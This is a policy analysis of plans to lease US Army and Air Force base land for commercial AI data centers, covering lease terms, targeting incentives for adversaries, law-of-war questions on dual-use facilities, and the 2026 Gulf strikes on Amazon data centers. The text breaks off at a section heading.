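# Commercial AI data centers on military bases: the risks of espionage, sabotage and long-range attack

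## Private data centers on military land: what is planned and on what terms

Since 2025 the US Army and the US Air Force have been offering private companies long leases on base land that the services want to keep but do not currently need. The companies would use the land for hyperscale data centers. These are very large computing facilities that draw tens of megawatts to gigawatts and serve many customers or train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Private investors would pay for the buildings and run them. Most of the computing would go to commercial customers, though in some plans the military takes a share.

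Such a lease puts a commercial data center next to a working military base, behind the same fence or just across it. A foreign military may want to know what the base's units are doing, or to stop them, while a foreign intelligence service may want the data center's data or model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Sharing the site could protect the data center better than a business park would, but it could also give an adversary a second reason to target the base. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the building is to military work, who rents space in it, whether military data is in the same complex, and how long the military service has committed to the lease.

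At least 19 bases have been included in offers. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any company has signed a data center lease for any of them, so what follows is mostly about plans, and many of the terms could still change.

### What stands on the site

A hyperscale data center is a group of huge, mostly windowless buildings. Their computing halls contain rows of racks that hold the servers, storage and networking equipment behind cloud services and AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.

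The halls depend on the equipment around them. A substation takes high-voltage power from the grid or an on-site power station and lowers the voltage. If the supply fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes until backup generators, usually diesel, take over. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so a cooling plant circulates air or liquid through the halls and releases the heat outdoors, often by evaporating water. Fiber-optic cables link the site to its customers and to other data centers. Computers called facility control systems run the power, cooling, fire protection and doors, and are usually separate from the machines that customers rent.

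At Fort Bliss, the Army base at El Paso in Texas, the Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at the start and a complex that needs 3 gigawatts by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity across its whole territory and has never seen demand much above 2.3 gigawatts (Texas Tribune, 2026). The complex would therefore use more electricity than the utility's 460,000 existing customers combined. The developers are to build their own power and water supply "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's connection, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss*. Army officials named combined-cycle gas turbines as the most likely source of power.

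### The enhanced use lease and the people in it

The legal instrument is the enhanced use lease, a long lease of military land under section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code. The land must be "non-excess", meaning that the service does not want to give it up, and the company must pay at least the fair market rent, in cash or in kind. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains the statute. By default, a lease lasts no more than five years and the military department can revoke it at will. The department's secretary may grant a longer term, or waive the right to revoke, after finding that this promotes the national defense or serves the public interest. A company is unlikely to put billions of dollars into a building on a five-year revocable lease, so in practice these projects depend on such a finding. The waiver also matters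 for security, because it affects how easily the service could end the lease if the threat to the base changed.

Section 2667 lets the military lease its land to companies, whereas other statutes let it buy energy or services that companies produce there. The department must normally hold a competition for the lease, and because the lease is a federal action, the National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental review. State and local governments may tax the lessee's interest, but not the land itself. Besides data centers, the Army is also using these leases for a munitions factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and for plants that process critical minerals.

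The authority to lease military land predates the AI boom, but the current push to use that authority for data centers came from Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directed the Defense Department and three other agencies to authorize data center construction on suitable federal land. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* cites this order and Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, a general order on American leadership in AI. The July order also revoked a Biden administration order that had directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for frontier AI data centers, on condition that renewable energy supported them.

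Several parties with different interests meet in a lease of this kind:

- The **service**, here the Army or the Air Force, is the landlord. For the Army projects the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction and real estate arm, negotiates the lease and gives technical advice, including on the environmental review.
- The **installation commander** is the officer responsible for the security and operation of the base. The statute gives the power to lease to the military department, so the commander may have to live with a neighbor whom someone else chose.
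- The **lessee** is the private company that leases the land and finances, builds and runs the data center.
- The **tenants** are the lessee's customers, who rent space or computing capacity. The military may be one of them.

### The sites

The Air Force was the first to offer land, in a notice of 15 October 2025 reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* gives the acreage. The Air Force later added three bases in Alaska, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade site on government contracting. The Army asked for proposals at four bases early in 2026. It then chose companies for two plots, and the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) gives their sizes. The Army's request of November 2026 covers nine bases,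 including two of the earlier four. Udinmwen (2026), in *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*, put the land at thousands of acres.

| Offer | Bases | Land | Source for the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Robins (Georgia) | About 3,100 acres, more than 2,100 of them at Edwards | AVweb |
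| Air Force, Alaska | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson, Clear Space Force Station | About 4,700 acres in 12 parcels | ExecutiveGov |
| Army, early 2026 | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood (Texas), Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Dugway Proving Ground (Utah) | 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, about 1,201 at Dugway | U.S. Army |
| Army, November 2026 | Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Blue Grass Army Depot (Kentucky), Pine Bluff Arsenal (Arkansas), Fort Rucker (Alabama), Fort McCoy (Wisconsin), Sierra Army Depot (California), Tooele Army Depot (Utah), Joint Base Lewis-McChord (Washington) | Thousands of acres | Udinmwen |

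The Air Force says it chose its five bases partly for their strategic importance, along with market analysis and available infrastructure. Edwards, for example, is the Air Force's main flight test center and houses prototypes of the B-21 bomber, and its parcels are at seven places on the base (Freeman, 2025, *Air Force Opens Bases for $500M AI Data Center Bids*).

The Air Force wanted only large projects, costing at least $500 million and adding at least 100 megawatts of demand, although a project could reach 100 megawatts in phases, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*. Interest has been uneven. At Arnold, none of the companies still in the running chose to bid by the 29 May 2026 deadline, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. National Law Review reports "mixed results" for the 2025 federal offers overall, and attributes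 them to developers' wariness of federal leasing rules, environmental review and base security requirements while comparable private land was still available.

The Army got further. On 26 March 2026 it announced that it had conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, for Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center operator jointly owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for Dugway. The selection gives each company the exclusive right to negotiate a lease. The Army projected first operations in fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and fiscal year 2029 at Dugway. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* put capacity at 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at Fort Bliss and 1 gigawatt at Dugway. These figures are uncertain. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, who oppose the Dugway project because they fear for their groundwater, put its capacity at 500 megawatts.

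The dated evidence suggests that neither company has signed a lease. In late April, Army officials told reporters that they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. On 21 May, Escobar (2026), the member of Congress for El Paso, wrote to the Secretary of the Army in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*. She treated even the term sheet, which outlines the deal before a lease, as still unsigned, and understood that the environmental review would start immediately after it was signed and end within the calendar year. For Dugway, KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal* still called the project a proposal on 29 August. Breaking Defense's *Companies to enter negotiations to build commercial data centers on Army installations* (2026) reported that the Army had hoped to sign the first lease of its wider private-capital program by 1 July,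 but that program covers far more than data centers. In its November request, the Army requires a finished environmental review before it executes any lease. If it follows the same order at Fort Bliss, a lease signed before the end of 2026 would be surprising, and the date for first operations looks optimistic.

The Fort Bliss plot lies along the base's fence line, close to residential districts. Escobar asked why the plot was there when the base is larger than Rhode Island, and reported the Army's answer that sites farther in could interfere with training and testing. According to contracting documents described in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026), an area at Fort Hood is also within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. The land a service can spare tends to be at the edge of a base, which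 keeps the lessee's workers and trucks away from military activity but leaves less of the base surrounding the data center.

The Army named no company for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg in March. It offered both bases again, on different terms, in a request for proposals dated 19 November 2026. Bidders may propose a power plant alone or a power plant with a data center. The Army prefers the combination and will not consider a data center alone. Proposals are due on 18 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) lists the next steps as selection, a binding term sheet and then a lease. The request is part of the Strategic Capital Initiative, the Army's February 2026 program for bringing private investment onto its land. An earlier round, for power plants only, led to conditional awards at six eastern bases in September.

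### Length, rent and who gets the computing

Each offer has its own lease length, though press reports sometimes give a single figure for all of these projects. The Air Force offered its five bases for up to 50 years, or longer if that promotes national defense or the public interest, according to its answer to a bidder quoted in Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*. In its early 2026 request, which led to the choice of Carlyle and CyrusOne, the Army also planned for 50 years. For the nine bases in the November request, the initial term is 25 years, which is still long enough to span several generations of chips and many installation commanders, and a developer must justify any renewal.

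The rent also takes different forms, and here the offers diverge in a way that matters for the rest of the subject.

The Army expects to receive computing power in return for the land at Fort Bliss and Dugway. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army will get a dedicated portion of each data center's computing power for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms, and Bisnow also described the share as a percentage of capacity. Nobody has made the percentage public. At Fort Bliss, the plan is for Carlyle to use most of the complex for its own business while the military has access to a more secure part. The written request was less specific about payment, allowing cash, payment in kind or a mixture, worth at least the fair market rent. The two sides therefore still have to negotiate the computing share, and it could change before they sign.

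In its request, the Air Force instead invites bids for "private commercial data center use", and it says in its answers to the public that the facilities will not primarily support mission data. It neither requires nor guarantees Air Force use of the facilities. If an Air Force unit later wanted to rent capacity, it would negotiate an agreement separate from the lease. In return for the lease, the service gets money or something of monetary value, plus first refusal on a developer's power during a grid outage.

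In the November request, the Army moves toward the Air Force's position on purchases. It commits to buying neither electricity nor computing, so the developer has to find customers for both. The Army prefers payment in kind, which must include emergency power for the base. Its first choice of data center is a hardened, physically isolated campus built to the intelligence community's standard for classified work. Such a campus would presumably have government agencies and their contractors as its main customers, even though the Army itself promises no business. Hyperscale facilities for AI and high-performance computing rank below it, with a target for power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or lower. This is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers, so 1.15 means an overhead of 15%. The request also favors "carrier-neutral" buildings, which let in any telecommunications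 company rather than only one.

In general, the lessee may sell whatever the military service has not taken as rent, to any customer the lease does not rule out. That could include cloud customers, AI developers and other firms that want their own racks. Security clauses and foreign-ownership rules limit the choice of customers, and Congress is arguing over how far they should go. At every site, the military is the landlord, but the data center is a commercial business that needs customers to repay its investors.

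The leases are easily confused with a separate Pentagon plan for AI infrastructure that the government would own. The administration asked for $46 billion for that infrastructure in its fiscal year 2027 budget proposal, according to MeriTalk, as part of a separate package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Mother Jones reported a request in May for an additional $30 billion for hyperscale data centers. A government-owned data center may well be on a base and may well attract an enemy, but the government decides who uses it and does not need outside customers to pay its costs. The leases raise questions of their own because they put commercial tenants on military land.

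### Why the services want them on bases

The clearest reason for leasing the land is money. Idle land earns nothing, and under these leases the lessee pays for construction, operation and eventual removal "at no upfront cost to taxpayers", in the Army's words. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, has described the aim as supplementing government funds with private capital in ventures that can support themselves without the Army as the only source of return. Because the projects must be commercially viable, the Army can demand only so much security before investors withdraw.

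The Army also wants the computing power. Its fact sheet on the projects, which KSL quoted, mentions AI, drone swarms and next-generation command and control, and Fitzgerald has called data centers a strategic priority for the whole department. This argument supports the military's need for more computing power, but it gives less support for putting that computing on a base, since the military can rent capacity elsewhere. It does not apply to the Air Force's offer, because the Air Force has not promised itself any of the computing.

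Fitzgerald cited El Paso's existing water and electricity infrastructure as a reason for choosing Fort Bliss, but that infrastructure could meet only part of the need, because the complex would require more power than the local utility's entire generating capacity. By November the Army had in effect reversed the argument, treating the power plant as the main project and the data center as an addition to it. National Law Review sees this as a response to the national shortage of generating capacity and the hostility that data centers now meet in many towns. In an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Federal land may free a developer from some local land-use rules, which could make bases more attractive to companies than they were in 2025.

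Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, told reporters that data centers are "essential parts of power projection" and that the need to protect the servers makes military installations a good place for them. Lieutenant General Christopher Mohan, head of Army Materiel Command, said companies already store goods in spare Army warehouses and ammunition bunkers because the storage is secure. The security argument has some merit, since a base already has a fence, guards and controlled gates before the lessee spends any money.

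The data center may not get all of that protection. The Air Force says that it will try, where feasible, to "move the fence" by drawing a new perimeter so that builders and operators can reach the data center without passing through base security. They would have to meet the base's own entry requirements only where the parcel's position rules this out. This is sensible for the base, which would otherwise have to screen a large construction workforce every day. But the data center would then be on military land outside the military's gate, with guards that the lessee would probably have to provide. An adversary may still regard such a site as military, even though the people inside have roughly the security of a private campus.

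## How a data center changes what an enemy gains by attacking a base

A military base's target profile is what an adversary would gain by attacking it, how easily the adversary could do so and what it would risk. A hyperscale data center changes some parts of that profile a great deal and others hardly at all, and some of the changes make an attack more attractive while others make it less so. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. That was the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

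### The factors in a target's value

The military value of destroying a data center depends on whose work it does. An enemy who destroyed the complex at Fort Bliss or Dugway would deprive the Army of computing it expects to use. If a data center on an Air Force base served only commercial customers, destroying its computers would not directly weaken the armed forces.

What an enemy gains also depends on the kind of military work the site does. Losing a site that runs AI models for units in combat hurts immediately, whereas losing one that trains new models mostly delays the next version. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, Just Security) points out that the time data takes to travel pushes militaries to place urgent computing close to the fighting. Data centers in Texas and Utah are far from the western Pacific, so most of their military work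 would probably be model training, analysis and planning. An enemy expecting a short war may not think disrupting that work is worth a scarce long-range missile.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* goes further and treats computing as combat power, because the Pentagon's cloud programs rely on the same commercial servers and electricity as industry. This fairly describes American data centers taken together, but it does not show that any single building is worth attacking.

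The largest change is in the base's economic value. Soldiers' wages support the nearby town, but disrupting them would not be reason enough for a foreign state to attack. A data center costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and other firms depend on it. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, observe that an attack harms both the operator and every organization that stores data or runs AI there. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, adds that hitting an American technology company puts pressure on Washington because such companies drive much of the growth in the US stock market. A data center would therefore give an adversary who wants to hurt the American economy a reason to attack the base, even without any particular quarrel with the units stationed there.

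Data centers can be the size of small cities, which makes them difficult to hide and very expensive to protect against physical attack, as UNIDIR notes. Their visibility matters less on a base, because every serious adversary already knows where the large American bases are. Companies that run Pentagon-only computing keep quiet about where the buildings are, partly because an enemy would have reason to target them, according to The Intercept. For these leases, by contrast, the Army has published the base, the acreage and the fact that it expects to get some of the computing. Satellite images still cannot show which servers do military work, but an enemy would no longer have to search the whole country for them.

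Unlike aircraft or troops, a data center also cannot be moved. It stays on its plot, with its power, water and fiber connections, for the 25 or 50 years of the lease. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which models how states compete over AI, compares data centers to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also notes that a long-range drone costs much less than a building full of sensitive equipment. The model is qualitative, so it can suggest why a state might target data centers but cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

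A data center's fixed location is a more serious weakness because the building would take so long to replace. Engineers can often repair a cratered runway in hours or days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that a 100-megawatt data center requires about 2,700 tons of copper, 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. The complex at Fort Bliss is supposed to be thirty times that size. Large transformers would probably be harder to replace than the steel and concrete. The institute gives a wait of more than two years for them in one passage and more than four in another, and counts only two American plants able to make the biggest units. An enemy could therefore cause a loss that outlasts the war, which is possible with few other targets on a base.

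A data center probably adds fewer civilians to a base than the size of its buildings suggests. Construction brings a large workforce for several years, but a finished data center needs few people for its area. At Fort Bliss, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, more civilians live just outside the fence. Others use the computing from hundreds of miles away and would suffer if a hospital or payment system that depends on it failed. Civilians nearby restrain an attacker who cares about the law or outside opinion, but not one who wants to frighten the public.

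### What an enemy gains if the work can move

For most of these factors, the damage depends on whether the work continues elsewhere. Commercial and military work differ in this respect, and an enemy may care about stopping only one of them.

Large cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites and can shift work between them. If one site is attacked, customers who have paid for that arrangement may suffer little more than slower service for a while. The enemy still destroys expensive equipment but does less damage to the wider economy. Copies help only if the other sites survive. In the Gulf, the normal backup arrangements failed because the strikes disabled several of Amazon's separate zones at once, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*. AI training is harder to move than ordinary cloud work. A developer can keep the model weights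 elsewhere, but to continue training it also needs tens of thousands of free chips, which may be unavailable in a shortage.

An AI developer can also attract an attack even if it sells nothing to the military. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a state that fears falling behind in AI has a reason to damage its rival's chips, electricity and water supplies as well as to build up its own. Such a state would therefore gain more by attacking a base whose data center trained a leading commercial model than one whose data center handled retail accounts, even if neither data center had a military customer.

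A military can sometimes move its computing work to other systems quickly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that when Russian missiles hit Ukraine's command infrastructure, the government shifted intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept operating with little disruption. If the Army's share of the Fort Bliss data center were ordinary cloud capacity with a tested replacement elsewhere, an attack there would cost the Army money and cause some delay, but the enemy would gain only a modest military advantage.

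Classified work is harder to move, because another building must meet the same security standard before it can take over. The isolated campus for classified work that the Army prefers in its November request should make spying harder. But fewer places could replace such a campus if an enemy destroyed it, unless the government pays for a second one and keeps spare capacity there. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025), a cloud engineer's argument for a new military doctrine, recommends spreading capacity over distant sites for this reason. It gives the example of South Korea, which gathered more than a thousand military computer systems into one center. North Korean hackers then broke into it and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files. Putting the systems in one place increased what the hackers could gain, as it would for an enemy planning a missile strike.

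Civilian and military work are not always easy to separate. A strike in Tehran in March hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard, disrupting their pay, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Banks, shipping companies and software suppliers in an American data center may also do work that the armed forces need. The lessee might not know about this work, and the base commander almost certainly would not.

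### Deterrence before a war and attraction during one

An attack on an American base is plainly an attack on the American armed forces. Supporters of these leases can reasonably argue that this protects the data center, because an adversary willing to burn down a private building might hesitate to kill soldiers.

How much protection a base adds depends on the attack, and it adds little against missiles. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute essay, say that being inside the United States already protects data centers from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. That protection also covers a business park in Ohio, where a foreign missile strike would start a crisis about as large as a strike on Fort Hood would.

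Putting a data center on a base may add more deterrence against a smaller attack, such as one by a drone that no government admits to having sent. Rough complains that the United States has no clear thresholds for responding to attacks on cloud infrastructure, and CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls for a new deterrence policy that protects data as well as life and health. If they are right, an adversary cannot easily predict how Washington would respond to damage to a private data center, but could be more confident that Washington would respond to an attack on a garrison.

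The same reasoning favors private sites once a war has begun. An enemy already firing at American bases has accepted the political consequences, so the presence of soldiers no longer deters it from striking a data center there. Striking a private site elsewhere would still require the enemy to widen the war to civilian industry. The base location might even help the enemy, which could present the strike as an attack on the military and leave the US government to explain what the building was for.

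A single strike would harm both the data center and the military only if the computing halls do military work or if the strike breaks something the base and the data center share. The plot at Fort Bliss is at the edge of a very large base, so one missile that destroyed the halls would not also destroy a headquarters miles away. The shared weakness is most likely to be electricity, because both services want to draw on the developers' power in an emergency. An enemy who hit the power plant while the public grid was down could stop the commercial computers and cut the base's power at the same time.

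A weaker state might also see the data center as the part of the base that it can attack at an acceptable risk. It could damage expensive property, kill few people and claim that its quarrel was with the company. RUSI describes similar aims for Iran in the Gulf, where it seeks to restore deterrence against stronger opponents by inflicting economic and reputational pain and exhausting costly air defenses. A commercial building could therefore make such a state more willing to attack the base.

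On balance, being on a base probably makes a data center safer in peacetime and in a limited crisis, especially against deniable attacks, and probably makes it less safe in a major war. Peacetime is much more common than major war, but a lease that lasts for decades has to work in both. No American case establishes how large either effect is.

### Three kinds of host

The effect of a data center also depends on how much the enemy already valued the base as a target. A military with a limited number of long-range weapons ranks its targets. Adding a data center to a base near the top of the list hardly changes the chance of an attack, because the enemy was going to attack it anyway. A base near the bottom, which the enemy would otherwise have ignored, may become one it considers attacking. In both cases, the data center increases the loss if an attack happens.

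Dugway Proving Ground is the clearest example of a base that an enemy would currently gain little by attacking. The Army uses this remote range in the Utah desert to test defenses against chemical and biological weapons. Destroying it would slow some research but would hardly affect a war lasting weeks or months. The planned data center, with part of its computing reserved for the Army, could easily become the base's most valuable target. An enemy would therefore gain much more from an attack than it would today, though the resulting risk may still be small.

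Dugway's remoteness is an advantage. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians live in the area, but there are no dense suburbs along the fence as there are at Fort Bliss. Dugway's laboratories handle dangerous agents, so the distance between them and the leased plot matters more than it would on an ordinary range. The Intercept draws a comparison with the missile silos of the Upper Midwest, the "nuclear sponge" meant to draw Soviet warheads toward farmland and away from cities. A remote data center might have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Northern Virginia has more than 300 data centers, a short drive from the Pentagon, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). Building the next one at Dugway might reduce the danger to civilians nationally, but people near Dugway would face a new risk and are entitled to an explanation.

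Fort Bragg and Fort Hood would be valuable targets even without a data center. Fort Bragg is home to the 82nd Airborne Division and Army special operations headquarters, and Fort Hood to much of the Army's armored force. An enemy could gain by delaying these units' departure for a war. That gain shrinks once they have left, because much of what remains is housing, workshops and training land. A data center would still be valuable then, so the base would stay worth attacking for longer.

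These bases also have the most people at risk. Tens of thousands of soldiers and family members live or work on them, and other families live close to the plots. The chance of an attack may rise proportionally less than at Dugway, but each attack, and each weapon that misses, could kill many more people. On the factors considered here, a data center with a large military share is harder to justify on these plots than in the desert.

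Clear Space Force Station in Alaska is at the opposite extreme. Its radars watch for ballistic missiles heading toward North America. A state planning a nuclear attack would already have a strong reason to disable them. Any other state would have a strong reason to leave them alone, since Washington could interpret a strike there as the start of a nuclear war. A commercial data center would barely change these incentives, because without military computing it would add little besides economic value to the target.

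The radar gives Clear extra protection because attacking the site risks escalation, but that does not make Clear a good host. If the enemy did strike, the company would lose its building in an attack that had nothing to do with it. An attack aimed only at the data center, or a fire of unknown cause, could also be mistaken in the first minutes for an attempt to disable the radar. Misjudging an attacker's intention would be serious at most bases, but at a missile-warning site it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons.

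### The law that applies to an attack

A hostile state may ignore the law of war, so the law is not a reliable defense. It still affects which attacks a state can justify to others, and it places duties on the United States as the defender.

The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified. The United States is bound by the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the older Hague Regulations, but these treaties contain no general test of what an army may attack. On that question, and on proportionality and precautions, it is subject to customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Russia has ratified the Protocol, but the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* explains that the Protocol does not apply directly to a state that has not ratified it. Customary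 law would therefore also govern targeting in a war between Russia and the United States.

Rules of customary law are harder to identify than those of a treaty. The yearbook chapter *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* found no single authoritative list of the Protocol rules that the United States accepts. The United States has also questioned the method of the best-known study of customary law, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). There is little dispute about the basic definition of a target, since the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses it.

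#### When a data center becomes a military objective

An army may lawfully attack an object only if it is a military objective. To qualify, the object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, however important it is to the economy.

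A data center that processes military intelligence or runs AI that supports targeting could meet the test for a military objective. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), published by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, calls the case for treating such a data center as an objective "a serious one", but adds that the public record does not show that the Gulf strikes were lawful. A contract between a cloud company and the Pentagon is not enough. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the particular building must serve the military or be expected with certainty to do so. Having trained a model that the military later used is not enough either, because the test depends on present and planned use.

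"Purpose" in the test for a lawful target means intended future use, and an attacker needs reliable evidence of that intention, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. It is not enough that a site could be converted to military use. A signed lease that reserved computing for Army weapons systems would be strong evidence, perhaps even before the machines ran any military work. An enemy could only speculate about future military use under an Air Force lease that did not guarantee it.

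Being on military land does not settle whether a data center is a lawful target. The "location" part of the definition concerns places whose position matters to operations, such as a bridge that carries enemy supplies, and Just Security stresses that an attacker must judge each object separately. Klonowska and Schmitt note, however, that lawyers disagree about civilian buildings inside a larger target such as a military base. In populated areas, the law forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate objectives as if they were one, a ban that the ICRC (2020) treats as absolute in a written submission on explosive weapons. A purely commercial data center at the edge of a base therefore has a good legal claim to protection, but an enemy can contest that claim on grounds that would not exist if the data center were in a business park.

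An attacker who is unsure whether an object is a military target should presume that it is civilian. The US Department of Defense adopted this position in the 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual, having earlier denied that customary international law required the presumption. The rule is hard to apply to a data center. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know which services a building supports.

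#### When part of the building does military work

A dual-use facility serves both civilian and military purposes. Under the majority view, military use of any part of a single structure makes the whole structure a military objective. The amount of civilian use does not affect this classification. Under the minority view, the rest of the building remains civilian if the attacker can identify and strike only the military part. Just Security's legal primer supports the minority view but acknowledges that the Pentagon's manual follows the majority view.

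Each structure on a site is judged separately. In the primer's example of a fuel depot, the tanks that hold military fuel are possible targets and the others remain civilian, whatever the owner calls the site. At Fort Bliss, if the military's part of the complex were a room or wing in a commercial hall, the entire hall would be a possible target under the majority view. If it were a detached building, the commercial halls would legally remain civilian, although blast and fire could still reach them.

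Shared power could undo some of that benefit. A power station that supplies a military command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its output goes to civilians. The plants that developers are to build under the Army's November request might qualify as military objectives because they supply the base, even if the data center next to them has no military customer. Whether attacking such a plant offered a definite military advantage would depend on how much the base relied on it at the time. The case would be much weaker for a plant that had never supplied the base and was unlikely to be needed than for one keeping a headquarters running.

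SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, holds that data centers should never count as lawful targets, and urges governments and companies to stop mixing military and civilian technology. Its position protects civilians better, but it is hard to reconcile with the accepted definition, which gives no category of ordinary civilian building permanent immunity. At the other extreme, the United States says that an army may attack objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, including industries whose revenue pays for the war. Most states and commentators reject this view. An enemy that adopted it could try to justify striking a data center that does no military work by pointing to the money the center earned, and the United States would find it hard to object.

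#### Civilian users, staff and data

An attacker may not strike even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm, such as choosing another weapon or time of day.

The United States and Israel treat an indivisible dual-use building as a military objective throughout, so they do not count damage to its civilian servers as civilian harm. The ICRC would count that damage, and would require the attacker to consider a narrower method, perhaps a cyber operation against the military part alone. The American view gives American commanders more freedom abroad, but applied to an American base, it gives the lessee's commercial customers less protection.

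Under each view, technicians and guards employed by the company are civilians, and the attacker must count their deaths and injuries even if the building is a lawful target. They lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR raises the possibility that staff who keep military systems running might come close to direct participation, but it doesn't decide where the threshold is. Ordinary maintenance of power and cooling in the United States seems well short of it.

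Harm at a distance counts if the attacker could foresee it and if it leads to injury, death or physical damage. The failure of a hospital's systems could qualify. Klonowska and Schmitt say that difficulty accessing a bank account would not, unless it led to something like severe hunger. It remains unsettled whether loss of function alone can count. Outsiders seldom know which services a building hosts, so the attacker's assessment may leave out much of the harm to users.

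UNIDIR and Klonowska and Schmitt agree that a building can be a military objective even if there are backup copies elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt add that copies reduce the advantage of destroying the building, which makes a given amount of civilian harm more likely to be excessive. A military that can move its work elsewhere therefore gives the enemy less to gain from an attack and strengthens the legal case against it.

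Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". Some argue that an object must be visible and tangible, so the rules on attacking objects don't cover deleting files if no equipment is damaged and no one is hurt. Others reply that losing medical or property records can hurt civilians as badly as losing a building. If data is an object, an attacker must weigh the destruction of civilian data as well as of the servers. But military data could then be a lawful target in its own right, and UNIDIR notes that an enemy might claim a right to destroy part of a data center to reach it.

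#### The duty to keep civilian and military objects apart

The defender also has duties under Article 58 of the Protocol, which requires states, to the maximum extent feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so the article does not bind it by treaty. A customary rule requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attack, and Klonowska and Schmitt cite the Pentagon's manual alongside it. An earlier text of that manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, referred to a defender's "obligation to separate military objectives from civilians and civilian objects". It is less clear that the United States accepts every detail of Article 58 as customary law.

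The leases run against the aim of the rule because they bring a civilian business to a military base and, at Fort Bliss, would place Army computing near residential districts. Neither is automatically unlawful. The duty covers only what is feasible, taking military needs into account, and its wording addresses parties to a conflict. But a gigawatt complex cannot be moved when a war begins. If the Army wants to keep the option of separating civilian and military work, it has to do most of the separating while the site and buildings are still being planned.

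Klonowska and Schmitt suggest several ways to separate military computing from civilian services. The military can avoid data centers that serve civilians, keep its classified work in physically separate ones, or at least stay out of buildings that support health care and banking. The Air Force's offer comes close to the first, provided no unit later rents space. The Army could do the second at Fort Bliss with a detached building that had its own power and cooling. The last would require the lessee to know which tenants provide critical services and keep them out of the halls the Army uses, which is difficult when tenants resell computing to their own customers.

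## Missile and drone attack: the 2026 Gulf strikes and the reach to US bases

Most of the evidence on attacks against commercial data centers comes from the Persian Gulf. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian sites across the region. It also hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Those buildings were within easy range of Iran, while bases in Texas and Utah are not, so only part of this evidence applies to the Army's and Air Force's plans.

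### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

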